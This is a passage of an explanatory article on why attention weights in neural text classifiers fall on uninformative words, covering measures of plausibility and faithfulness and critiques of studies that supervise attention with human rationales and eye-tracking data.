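# Why attention in neural text classifiers settles on the wrong words, and what corrects it

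## How text classifiers use attention, and what counts as a wrongly focused word

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a restaurant review, or hateful, offensive or normal for a social media post. People label a set of example texts, and training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels match theirs. Many classifiers contain an attention layer, which gives each word of the text a weight. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the classifier predicts from the weighted words. Attention often raises accuracy, and developers often display the weights as a heat map and read them as an explanation of the prediction. But a classifier may label a review correctly while most of the weight is on "the" or a comma.

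### From words to a prediction

A neural network computes with numbers, so the classifier first replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang et al., 2016) uses 200 numbers per word. Most classifiers then pass these vectors through an encoder, which mixes information from the surrounding words into each one, so that "good" after "not" can get a different vector from "good" alone. The resulting vector for word j is written h_j.

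The attention layer turns each vector into one number, the attention score a_j. In additive attention the formula is

u_j = tanh(M h_j + b)

a_j = u_j · V

Here M is a table of learned numbers, b and V are learned vectors, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Yang and colleagues compare V to a fixed query, "what is the informative word", that the layer applies to every word. V starts out random, and ordinary training adjusts it using only the errors in the predicted labels, without any labels for which words are informative.

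The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights:

α_j = exp(a_j) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. A word whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The weight also depends on the other words in the text, so the same score yields a smaller share in a longer text. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) therefore treats the score as a measure of a word's absolute importance and the weight as its importance within one text.

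To predict, the classifier adds up the weighted vectors and compares the sum with another learned vector, W. Sun and Lu show that for two labels this amounts to giving each word a polarity score, s_j = h_j · W, and averaging these scores by weight:

s = Σ_j α_j s_j

If s is positive, the label is positive. The probability of that label is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

A toy classifier with no encoder represents each word j of the invented review "this soup was simply wonderful" as two numbers, h_j. It scores each word with a_j = V · tanh(h_j), the short formula that Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022) adopted in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* to save parameters. Here V is (2.5, 0) and W is (0, 1). The first number for "soup" is 1.1, and tanh(1.1) is 0.80, so its score is 2.5 × 0.80 = 2.

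| Word | Vector h_j | Attention score a_j | exp(a_j) | Attention weight α_j | Polarity score s_j | α_j × s_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| this | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 |
| soup | (1.1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.564 | 0 | 0 |
| was | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 |
| simply | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 |
| wonderful | (0.42, 4) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.207 | 4 | 0.83 |

The last column sums to 0.83, so the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.696. This label is correct, but "soup" is a wrongly focused word because it has a high attention weight, more than half of the total, and gives no evidence for the label.

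If every word had received the same weight of 0.2, the probability would have been 0.690, which is practically the same. Real classifiers behave similarly. When Yang and colleagues replaced the learned weights in their network with simple averaging, accuracy fell on all six of their datasets, but only by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Getting the weights right therefore does little to improve such a classifier during training.

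### Attention in a transformer

Many recent classifiers build on BERT, a transformer: a stack of attention layers in which every token (a word or piece of a word) gives weights to every other. BERT puts a marker token, written CLS for "classification", in front of the text, and the classifier reads the label off the marker's vector after the last layer. The marker's attention to token j is

α_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d)

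where the network computes q from the marker's vector and k_j from the vector of token j, and d is the length of both lists. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with that length. The softmax is the same as before. Only the scoring differs: q changes from text to text, whereas V stayed fixed.

The standard small BERT runs this computation in 12 layers with 12 parallel "heads" each, so a single text yields 144 sets of marker weights, and researchers have to choose which to treat as the model's attention. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, used layer 8, head 7, after finding that any head in layers 6 to 11 worked about equally well for their method. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, also tried averaging the weights that all tokens, not just the marker,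 give to a word.

Whichever set one picks, the last column of the table above has no counterpart in BERT, because a word also influences the label through the other heads and through the mixing in earlier layers. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suspect that this mixing is why attention weights often misrepresent how important the input words are.

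### Three meanings of "wrong"

The weight on "soup" does not lead to an error, but it disagrees both with people, who would point to "wonderful", and with the classifier, which relies on "wonderful" too. Whether a weight agrees with people, whether it agrees with what the classifier relies on, and whether it leads to an error are separate matters. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls the first plausibility, defined as how convincing an explanation is to people, and the second faithfulness, defined as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process.

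An attention weight can look wrong to people and still accurately explain a classifier's output. Suppose that nearly all the toy classifier's training reviews that mention soup happened to be positive, so that "soup" now has a polarity score of 2 and "wonderful" only 1, while the weights stay the same. "Soup" now supplies 1.13 of a total of 1.33, and the classifier labels the review positive with a probability of 0.79. People would still object to the weight on "soup", but it is accurate for this classifier. Now suppose the same classifier is given "this soup was simply dreadful", with an attention score of 1 and a polarity score of −1 for "dreadful". The total is 0.92, so the classifier wrongly labels the review positive, and the weight on "soup" shows where the error came from. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, count a model as interpretable in such a case, where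 the output is incorrect but the explanation of it is faithful.

A classifier can also rely on words that people consider important and still choose the wrong label. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) describes an antisemitic post that annotators labelled as hate speech. The paper uses LIME, which estimates each word's influence by altering the text and recording how the prediction changes, to find the words that mattered most to a BERT classifier. The annotators had also marked several of these words, but BERT labelled the post offensive rather than hate speech.

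An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg regard as potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the program reasoned. Because a plausible explanation can mislead people this way, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

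Studies do not always mean the same thing by wrongly focused words. Zhao and colleagues compare attention weights with readers' eye movements. They blame wrong focus on insufficient learning, meaning that training stopped or the data ran out before attention found the informative words. The dispute over whether attention explains predictions is mostly about faithfulness, or whether the weights reflect how the model reached its prediction. Some researchers check the weights against a lexicon, a list of sentiment words, but this can also mislead. *Less is More* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2020) discusses the review "this place is small and crowded but the service is quick", whose correct label is negative. Judged by a sentiment lexicon, a high weight on "quick" would be correct, even though it pushes the prediction toward positive.

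### What people mark and where their eyes rest

A human rationale is the set of words an annotator marks as the reason for a label, usually recorded as 1 for a marked word and 0 for the rest. In the HateXplain data, two or three annotators marked each hateful or offensive post. They marked between five and six tokens on average, while posts in the whole dataset average about 23. Annotators often marked different words, and Muscato and colleagues report an agreement of 0.49 for these rationales, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and 0.62 for a similar Portuguese dataset. Some of the disagreement is about how much to mark. In the crowded restaurant example, Choi and colleagues accept either "crowded" alone or "this place is small and crowded" as a rationale for the negative label.

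Eye-tracking gives each word a graded value, whereas a rationale either includes a word or leaves it out. Zhao and colleagues use four measures: the number of times readers' eyes rest on a word, the length of the first rest, the total length of all rests, and the rereading time, which is the total minus the first rest. They add up each measure over the readers of a sentence and scale the values to sum to 1, like attention weights. In "the film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", "mesmerizing" received 0.32 of all rests and "the" 0.02. But "achieves" received 0.24, more than "poetry" with 0.15, though it is little help in judging whether the film is good. Readers look at the words they need to understand a sentence, which are not always the words that justify a label.

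### Measures of plausibility

Suppose an annotator marks "simply wonderful" in the soup review. The simplest comparison takes the N words with the highest attention weights and N words marked by people, and calculates the share they have in common. With N = 2, the classifier's words are "soup" and "wonderful", so the overlap is 0.5. Token F1 balances the share of the classifier's words that people marked against the share of people's words that the classifier chose. It is also 0.5 here, or 50 on a 100-point scale. DeYoung and colleagues also use a stricter measure, intersection over union, which divides the number of shared words by the number of words that either side chose. It counts a match only above a threshold of 0.5, so the soup review, at 1/3, is not a match.

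AUC, the area under the curve, does not require choosing N. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word has a higher weight than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting half. The soup review has six such pairs. "Wonderful" has a higher weight than "this" and "was", "simply" ties with both, and "soup" has a higher weight than either marked word. The AUC is therefore 3 out of 6, or 0.5, which is what random weights would give on average. DeYoung and colleagues report a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Its chance level is roughly the share of words that people marked, so 0.4 can be a good value for a long text with few marked words.

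For eye-tracking values the usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation,

1 − 6 Σ d_j² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of words and d_j is the difference between word j's place in the two orderings. If attention and readers order five words identically except that the top two are swapped, the result is 0.9. If the top and bottom words are swapped, it is −0.6. Zhao and colleagues drop the minus sign before averaging over sentences, so in their figures a sentence that attention orders backwards counts as agreement.

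### Measures of faithfulness

To test which words a model relies on, researchers remove some and run the model again. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures of how much this lowers the probability of the label the model predicted from the full text. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the highlighted words, so a high value means those words mattered. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain, so a low value means they were enough to support the prediction.

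In the original toy classifier, removing "soup" raises the probability from 0.696 to 0.870, because the softmax gives most of the freed weight to "wonderful". Comprehensiveness is therefore −0.174. With "soup" alone the probability is 0.500, so sufficiency is 0.196. For "wonderful", comprehensiveness is 0.196 and sufficiency is −0.286, both much better. Some papers, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, so the sign convention needs to be checked before figures from different papers are compared.

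On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention agreed better with the annotators than LIME did (an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores). LIME was more faithful, in that removing the words it found hurt the prediction more (a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores). Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether agreement with human rationales correlates with faithfulness in three language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Across about 400 examples per model, the correlation stayed within 0.04 of zero. A sample of that size could have missed a correlation below about 0.14, but not a strong one.

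These tests also have a weakness, because a text with words deleted is unlike anything in the training data. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates positive with a score of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72. Filling the gaps with words from other texts gives 0.61, which makes the same two words look much less sufficient for the prediction. They recommend using both methods and comparing each result with random sets of words of the same size. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes evaluating faithfulness as an open problem.

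### Attention supervision

If the weights disagree with people, one can train them to agree. Attention supervision adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + μ × distance(attention, human target)

The classification loss is low when the correct label gets a high probability, and μ sets the weight given to agreement with people. A row of 0s and 1s may not sum to 1, so Choi and colleagues multiply it by a constant and then apply a softmax. With their usual constant of 3, the rationale "simply wonderful" becomes a target of 0.465 for each of the two marked words and 0.023 for each of the others. They measure the distance from this target with the cross-entropy, −Σ_j target_j × ln α_j.

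The distance for the toy classifier is 2.06. The classification loss is −ln 0.696 = 0.36, so with μ = 1, the value Choi and colleagues used for film reviews, the total is 2.42. If training changes the attention scores to 2 for "simply" and "wonderful" and 0 for the rest, the distance falls to 1.02, close to its minimum of 0.97. The minimum is above zero because the distance is a cross-entropy and the target is spread over several words. The probability of "positive" rises to 0.84, the classification loss falls to 0.17, and the total falls to 1.19. Both parts of the loss fall because more attention goes to "wonderful", the word that carries the evidence.

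In the classifier that relies on "soup", the same shift in attention reduces the distance just as much, but it lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.79 to 0.63, at least until training has also revised the polarity scores. With μ = 1 the total loss still falls, from 2.30 to 1.48. With μ = 0.1 it rises from 0.44 to 0.57, so training does not favor the shift. Values of μ do not carry over between studies that measure distance differently. Eilertsen and colleagues set μ to 10, but they use the average squared difference between the weights and the raw 0s and 1s, which is much smaller. If two words of five are marked, that distance cannot fall below 0.1, since the marks sum to 2 and the weights to 1.

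## Film-review classifiers compared with readers' eye movements

Zhao and colleagues concluded that a sentiment classifier mostly gives weight to the words readers' eyes rest on. They attribute the exceptions to insufficient learning of attention, and report that training on eye-tracking values corrects the error and raises F1. The comparison is useful because the readers and the classifiers worked on the same sentences. But the explanation is an inference, and most of the gains come from a handful of sentences.

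### The readers and the classifiers

The eye-tracking values came from two public collections. ZuCo supplied 400 sentences from film reviews (140 positive, 137 negative and 123 neutral). Twelve people read them at their own speed and, to keep them attentive, had to rate the film's quality after 47 of them. ETSA-II supplied 392 sentences from Amazon film reviews and Twitter posts (247 negative and 145 positive). Its seven readers labelled every sentence as positive or negative, the same task as the classifier's, while the ZuCo readers mostly just read.

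The two eye-tracking collections, ZuCo and ETSA-II, contain only a few hundred sentences, too few to train a classifier, so Zhao and colleagues used them whole as test sets. They trained their classifiers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 film-review sentences with sentiment scores from 0 to 1. They treated scores up to 0.4 as negative, scores above 0.6 as positive, and those in between as neutral. For ZuCo, they kept the neutral sentences and removed any that also appear in ZuCo, which left 11,294 for training. For ETSA-II, they dropped the neutral sentences, which left 9,571.

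The classifiers had no encoder, so the attention layer directly weighted the word vectors. These were pretrained on large amounts of text (fastText for ZuCo and GloVe for ETSA-II), and each word had the same vector in every sentence. Zhao and colleagues had tried adding an LSTM, an encoder that processes the words in order, but left it out because it significantly changed how the attention weights were spread. They also excluded BERT from the comparison with readers because it splits words into pieces, while eye-tracking gives one value per word.

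Leaving out the encoder cost some accuracy. The F1 scores of the classifiers with and without an attention layer were:

| Classifier | ZuCo, no attention | ZuCo, attention | ETSA-II, no attention | ETSA-II, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting vectors, no encoder | 63.13 | 61.31 | 72.26 | 75.85 |
| GloVe, no encoder | 64.04 | 64.30 | 77.38 | 79.08 |
| fastText, no encoder | 64.63 | 65.92 | 79.43 | 77.91 |
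| Best vectors with LSTM | 66.91 | 67.01 | 79.47 | 81.33 |
| Best vectors with two-way LSTM | 67.27 | 67.55 | 80.71 | 82.26 |

Zhao and colleagues write that attention raised F1 by between 0.1 and 3.59 points, but their figures also include falls of 1.82 points for the random vectors on ZuCo and 1.52 points for fastText on ETSA-II. The best classifier without an encoder on ETSA-II was therefore fastText with no attention, which scored 79.43, compared with 79.08 for the classifier whose attention they went on to study. BERT, which they ran only for reference, reached 72.54 on ZuCo and 84.99 on ETSA-II, well above every classifier in the table.

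### Where attention and readers agreed

The four words with the highest attention in each sentence overlapped with the four that readers looked at longest by about 50% on ZuCo and about 40% on ETSA-II. In a 17-word sentence, two random sets of four words overlap by 24% on average, so the classifiers did clearly better than chance but still missed half or more of the words readers looked at longest.

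The rank correlations are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report correlations of 0.22 on ZuCo and 0.20 on ETSA-II between the classifier's weights and random weights, and they take these low figures as evidence that training rather than chance produced the weights. But they averaged the absolute values of the correlations. For a 17-word sentence, the correlation between two unrelated orderings has a standard deviation of 0.25 around zero and an average absolute value of 0.20. Their figures are therefore what chance produces, and a correlation between attention and readers' eye movements is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds 0.2. On both collections, attention correlated better with readers' eye movements than with random weights, more so on ZuCo, though Zhao and colleagues do not call the correlation strong.

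They also checked which parts of speech ranked highest. For each one, they divided its share of the three highest-ranked words by its share of the words in the sentence, so 1 means no preference. For readers, the table gives the range of four values, one per eye-tracking measure.

| | ZuCo: attention | ZuCo: readers | ZuCo: random | ETSA-II: attention | ETSA-II: readers | ETSA-II: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
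| Adjectives | 1.67 | 1.83–2.07 | 1.13 | 2.87 | 1.66–1.79 | 1.10 |
| Adverbs | 1.11 | 1.40–1.53 | 1.11 | 1.97 | 1.19–1.44 | 1.16 |
| Nouns | 1.61 | 1.43–1.56 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 1.29–1.33 | 0.98 |
| Verbs | 1.41 | 1.16–1.27 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.24–1.31 | 0.90 |

On ZuCo, the classifier favored nouns and verbs somewhat more than readers did, and adverbs no more than random weights would. This is at least consistent with attention settling on the wrong words. On ETSA-II, the classifier picked adjectives far more often than readers did, and its attention also fell on more words from a sentiment dictionary than the readers' eyes did. The preference for adjectives is an error if judged by eye movements, but the classifier did better than the readers if judged by sentiment words. Zhao and colleagues count the ETSA-II result as a success for attention, and then use the same readers as the standard for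 correcting it.

Zhao and colleagues compared the attention weights in correctly and incorrectly labelled sentences on six statistics, such as the range and the standard deviation. They found a significant difference in only one of twelve comparisons and concluded that they could treat all sentences alike. But these statistics measure how uneven the weights are, not which word has which weight. If "soup" and "wonderful" swapped weights in the review from the previous section, all six would stay the same. Zhao and colleagues also set a strict significance threshold of 0.001, so a fairly clear difference could count as no difference. The test therefore doesn't show whether the classifier's errors came from giving weight to the wrong words.

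### Eye movements as a second training task

To correct the weights, Zhao and colleagues gave the classifier a second output. Besides the label, it now had to predict an eye-tracking value for each word, and since both outputs depended on the same attention layer, errors in the second task changed the attention weights too. They trained one version for each eye-tracking measure:

| Second task | F1 on ZuCo | Gain | F1 on ETSA-II | Gain |
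|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.92 | | 79.08 | |
| Number of rests | 68.71 | 2.79 | 80.06 | 0.98 |
| Length of first rest | 66.69 | 0.77 | 80.39 | 1.31 |
| Total length of rests | 68.57 | 2.65 | 79.94 | 0.86 |
| Rereading time | 66.65 | 0.73 | 80.01 | 0.93 |

All eight figures rise, but the gains cover too few sentences to be strong evidence. On ZuCo's 400 test sentences, a gain of 2.79 points is about 11 sentences and a gain of 0.73 points is about 3. On ETSA-II, the gains are 3 to 5 sentences out of 392. The standard error of a score of this size is 2.3 points on ZuCo and 2.0 on ETSA-II.

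That calculation is a little too strict, because both classifiers label the same sentences and only those that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If there were 40 such sentences out of 400 and the classifiers were equally good, chance would still produce a difference with a standard deviation of about 6 sentences, or 1.6 points. Gains of 2.8 and 2.7 are suggestive, and the others are well within what chance would produce. The eight gains are also not independent, because the four on each collection are measured against the same baseline, and one unlucky baseline run would raise them all. Zhao and colleagues report a single figure per classifier, with no repeated runs from different random starting points.

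Zhao and colleagues also do not explain how they divided their eye-tracking data. The second task needs sentences with eye-tracking values, and the only ones in this study are in ZuCo and ETSA-II, which are the test sets. If they trained on the eye-tracking values of the test sentences, the classifier had already seen those sentences, without their labels but with a hint about which words mattered. If they held some sentences back for testing, the comparison is uneven, because the baseline scores are identical to the earlier ones on the full collections. They may have used cross-validation, training on most of the sentences, testing on the rest and rotating until every sentence had been tested, which would be sound. The same doubt applies to the finding that attention correlated better with readers after the extra training, since improvement on the trained sentences would show only that the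 second task worked as intended.

Zhao and colleagues did not try random or shuffled targets either. In a shuffled control, each word would receive the eye-tracking value of another word in the same sentence. If F1 rose just as much, the gain would come from adding any second task, which can reduce overfitting, rather than from the readers' eye movements.

### Did attention learn too little?

The results of Zhao and colleagues do not show that attention focuses on the wrong words because it has learned too little. The argument for insufficient learning is that attention generally puts weight on important words but also on some wrong ones, and that eye-tracking improves both its agreement with readers and the F1 score. If too little training caused the wrong focus, the gap between attention and readers should shrink as a classifier gets more sentences or more passes through them. The study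 did not measure this, because it used one amount of training data per test set and did not vary the length of training.

The classifier's design also explains at least some of the disagreement. Without an encoder, a word's attention score depends only on its fixed vector, so "achieves" has the same score in every sentence. If it ranks above "film" in one review, it ranks above "film" in all of them. Readers may linger on "achieves" because of the phrase around it and skip it elsewhere, and no amount of training would let this classifier reproduce that pattern. Adding an LSTM raised F1 on ETSA-II to 81.33 without any eye-tracking, more than any of the eye-tracking versions reached.

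Eye movements may also be the wrong standard for judging a classifier's attention. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* examines how people read when they have a question to answer. In a review that eLife published with the paper, one referee objected that gaze durations mainly reflect how long a word takes to process. Readers look longer at a long or rare word even if it is irrelevant to the question. By that account, it is not an error for a classifier to give a rare noun less weight than readers do.

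Zhao and colleagues illustrate the correction with three sentences from ETSA-II. In one, training on eye-tracking data raised the weight on "best" and "television". The increase for "best" is easy to defend, but moving weight onto "television" would make the classifier agree better with its readers while paying more attention to a word that doesn't indicate whether a review is favorable.

Insufficient learning remains a plausible guess, and researchers can test it directly by following a classifier's weights through training.

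### Borrowing eye movements from other texts

Collecting eye-tracking data for every new task is rarely practical. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), a review, lists expensive equipment and privacy among the obstacles and notes that the data are usually missing when a model is in use. In *Sequence classification with human attention*, Barrett, Bingel and colleagues (2018) avoided the need to collect eye-tracking data for each task by taking eye movements from one set of texts and labels from another, with no overlap between them.

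They started from the argument that attention is insufficiently learned without large amounts of data, and that human attention can stand in for the missing examples when data are scarce. They did not test the first claim themselves, but cite two earlier papers for it, one of them on machine translation for languages with little training text.

The classifier encoded text with a bidirectional LSTM, and its attention layer turned scores into weights by simple division, α_j = a_j / Σ_k a_k, without the exponential used in softmax. Training drew each batch at random, with weighted odds, from either the labelled data or the eye-tracking texts. On labelled batches, the classifier learned to predict the labels. On eye-tracking batches, training ignored labels and reduced the squared difference between the classifier's attention and the readers' values. A factor λ between 0.2 and 1 set the strength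 of this correction.

The eye-tracking texts were 2,368 sentences from the Dundee corpus (20 newspaper articles read by ten people) and 700 sentences from ZuCo, including its film reviews. For each word, Barrett and colleagues took the mean duration of a single fixation (a pause of the eye on the word), averaged it over readers, and scaled it from 0 to 1. They chose this measure because it worked better than the others they tried, such as the number of fixations.

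Barrett and colleagues also included a control that Zhao and colleagues lack. Readers look longer at rare words, so word frequencies might work as well as eye-tracking data. To test this, Barrett's team trained a third classifier the same way, but with the target changed from reading time to word rarity in the British National Corpus, a large sample of English. The F1 scores below are averages over ten random starting points.

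| Task | Training sentences | Attention from labels only | With word rarity | With eye-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tweets | 7,177 | 35.70 | 37.78 | 40.23 |
| Positive tweets | 7,177 | 63.63 | 64.78 | 64.96 |
| Negative text messages | 7,177 (tweets) | 43.77 | 45.24 | 45.77 |
| Positive text messages | 7,177 (tweets) | 57.08 | 57.45 | 58.50 |
| Sentences with grammatical errors | 28,731 | 83.84 | 83.89 | 84.28 |
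| Abusive tweets, smaller set | 5,529 | 68.29 | 68.54 | 69.30 |
| Abusive tweets, larger set | 11,225 | 74.16 | 75.48 | 75.61 |
| Mean | | 60.92 | 61.88 | 62.67 |

Eye-tracking improved every task, by 1.75 points on average. Word rarity, which can be taken from a downloadable frequency list, also improved every task, by 0.96 points on average, a little over half as much. Eye-tracking added 0.79 points beyond that. Barrett and colleagues found both differences significant across the tasks taken together, but they ran the significance test on only one of the ten starting points. They chose the settings for each task by performance on separate development data, with 75 combinations of learning rate, λ and coin weight for the classifiers with an extra target. For the plain classifier, only the three learning rates make a difference. The wider choice of settings could explain part of the lead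 over the plain classifier, but not the lead of eye-tracking over word rarity, since both had the same 75 combinations.

The results only partly fit the hypothesis that attention needs a lot of data, which predicts the largest gains where data are scarcest. Grammatical error detection had by far the most training sentences and gained least, 0.44 points. But the smallest dataset, with 5,529 tweets, gained 1.01 points, while one twice its size for the same kind of task gained 1.45. Negative tweets gained the most, 4.53 points, while positive tweets gained only 1.33 from the same sentences. The tasks differ in too many ways for these results to refute the hypothesis. A clean test would train on a single task with progressively smaller training sets.

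Barrett and colleagues inspected the attention patterns by eye. Without eye-tracking data, the classifier typically gave above-average weight to only one or two continuous stretches of a sentence, and often to function words such as "the". With eye-tracking data, it spread the weight over more places. Their one example is a tweet that says sorry, denies being sexist and then complains about double standards. The hate speech classifier moved weight onto "BUT", "double standards" and "certain rules", while the classifier for grammatical errors moved it onto "standards", which disagrees with the "a" before it. They call the example hand-picked but typical. This is evidence about plausibility, which the researchers judged themselves, and they did not count how often the pattern held.

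### Predicted reading time as the attention weight

Long, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *A Cognition Based Attention Model for Sentiment Analysis*, replaced the learned attention weights with weights based on predicted reading times. They fitted a regression that predicts how long readers look at a word from features such as its length, part of speech and position in the grammar of the sentence. They then applied it to reviews without eye-tracking data and set each word's attention weight to its predicted reading time divided by the total for the sentence. They weighted the sentences within a document in the same way.

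The test data were IMDB film reviews with ten possible ratings and two sets of Yelp reviews with five. Accuracy depended heavily on whose eye movements had gone into the regression:

| Source of attention weights | IMDB | Yelp 2013 | Yelp 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LSTM only) | 44.3 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Learned from the reviews | 48.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Reading time, GECO (a novel) | 48.9 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
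| Reading time, Dundee (newspapers) | 46.8 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Reading time, Mishra and colleagues (short texts for sentiment judgments) | 44.7 | 61.0 | 61.3 |

Reading time predicted from GECO, a collection of eye movements from people reading an Agatha Christie novel, beat learned attention by 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 points on the three datasets. Reading time predicted from either of the other two collections lost on all three. Long and colleagues suggest that GECO did best because it has more readers and its text is closer to reviews. But a novel is an odd match for reviews, and the collection whose readers were judging sentiment, as the classifier does, did worst. On Yelp, it scored below even the LSTM with no attention.

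Training used 80% of each collection, about 63,000 reviews for the smaller Yelp set and 185,000 for the larger. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain the errors of learned attention on these sets. The gain from reading time was largest on the biggest set, the reverse of what the data-shortage hypothesis predicts, though this comparison covers only three datasets.

The regression explained between 27% and 32% of the variation in real reading times, and a word's length and complexity were among its most important features. Long and colleagues conclude that reading time depends more on such surface properties than on a word's deeper context. Their example is a review of a hotel "lucky to receive 2stars". Learned attention spread its weight almost evenly, while weights based on predicted reading time were highest for "2stars" and "receive". A person would pick "2stars", but "receive"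 ranks high for reasons unrelated to the rating.

### Eye movements and transformers

A transformer such as BERT starts with much more knowledge of language than Zhao and colleagues' classifier, so it should have less to learn from readers' eye movements. The experiments support this, and they include the random control that the film-review study lacks.

McGuire and Tomuro (2021), in *Relation Classification with Cognitive Attention Supervision*, trained BERT to name the relation between two people, places or things in a sentence, such as employer or birthplace. They had 509 training examples and 57 test examples from ZuCo. Supervising attention with human reading data should help when training examples are this scarce. They trained the attention of BERT's CLS token, averaged over its 12 heads, to match readers' total reading times. As a control, they trained another BERT with random numbers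 from the same range in place of the reading times.

| Training | Accuracy | Overlap with readers, top four tokens | Distance from readers' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.88 | 17.4 | 0.44 |
| Labels and reading times | 0.87 | 48.6 | 0.04 |
| Labels and random values | 0.85 | 33.8 | 0.05 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly, but with 57 test examples, each worth 1.8 points, this experiment could not have detected a gain of the size that Barrett and colleagues report. Random targets produced about half of the improvement in overlap that real reading times did, and nearly all of the reduction in distance. The random targets had this effect because McGuire and Tomuro divided every reading time by the longest in the sentence before applying the softmax, so all values lay between 0 and 1 and no word's target could be more than 2.7 times another's. Any such target, random or real,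 pushes attention toward an even spread, which is closer to the readers than BERT's usual concentration of weight on a few tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that attention moved closer to readers after training, but they would need the same control to show that the eye-tracking values caused the change.

The most thorough recent test on film reviews comes from Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2025), in *From Human Reading to NLM Understanding*. They used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and the eye movements of 12 GECO readers, and trained a separate model for every reader because people read so differently. They combined the eye-tracking task with the sentiment task in several ways. For the film reviews (the Stanford collection again, with two labels), the results averaged over readers were:

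| Training | Accuracy | Correlation with readers, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Eye movements first, then sentiment | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Alternating between the two | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Sentiment together with predicted eye movements | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Eye movements first, then only the output layer on sentiment | 0.76 | 0.29 |

Alternating between the two tasks, much as Barrett and colleagues did, nearly tripled the correlation with readers and left accuracy unchanged. Training on eye movements that another model had predicted for the reviews did the same. The model in the last row agrees with readers about as well as any of the others but classifies poorly, because most of its network could not adapt to the task. Like Zhao and colleagues, Dini and colleagues dropped the signs of the correlations, so the lowest values in the table are hard to tell from chance. They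 also measured the correlation on sentences from the novel, not on the reviews. An accuracy of 0.93 leaves little room for improvement, so their result applies more to strong models with enough data than to the small classifiers for which Zhao and colleagues proposed the correction.

How closely a transformer's attention matches readers' gaze also depends on the type of transformer. Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, found a weaker match for a decoder, which generates text one token at a time, than for an encoder like BERT. Most of today's most capable models are decoders.

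Recent work with eye movements has largely left attention weights aside. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a shift to the later stages of language-model training, where developers adjust a model to people's preferences. In *AlEYEgnment*, for example, Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025) penalized a model for differences between its internal representation of a sentence and one computed from readers' gaze, which improved its judgments of whether English sentences are grammatical. On the same dataset, CoLA, Dini and colleagues' models scored 0.60 without eye movements and between 0.41 and 0.56 with the methods that had preserved accuracy on film reviews. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison cannot show that eye movements are more useful for training sentence representations than for training attention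 weights.

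## Restaurant-review classifiers compared with words people highlighted

Highlights, unlike eye movements, show which words people would give as reasons for a label. *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2020) compared the words people highlighted in restaurant reviews with the attention weights of neural networks that labelled the same reviews. Two of the networks labelled 50-word reviews almost equally well, with accuracies of 91% and 93%. The first read each review only from left to right, and its weights matched people's highlights little better than chance. The second read in both directions, and its weights matched the highlights nearly as well as different people's highlights matched each other. Insufficient learning does not easily explain this difference, since both networks trained on the same reviews and learned the task.

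### Collecting the highlights

The reviews came from Yelp. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labeled each review positive, negative or neither and highlighted the words that indicated that sentiment. Because these workers earn more by finishing faster, Sen and colleagues first checked whether they took care. On average, workers spent 44 seconds on a 50-word review and marked 9 words, and spent 70 seconds on a 100-word review and marked 13. Sen and colleagues took the increase as a sign that the choices were not random. But someone marking words at random might also mark more of them in a longer text, so the agreement between workers is better evidence.

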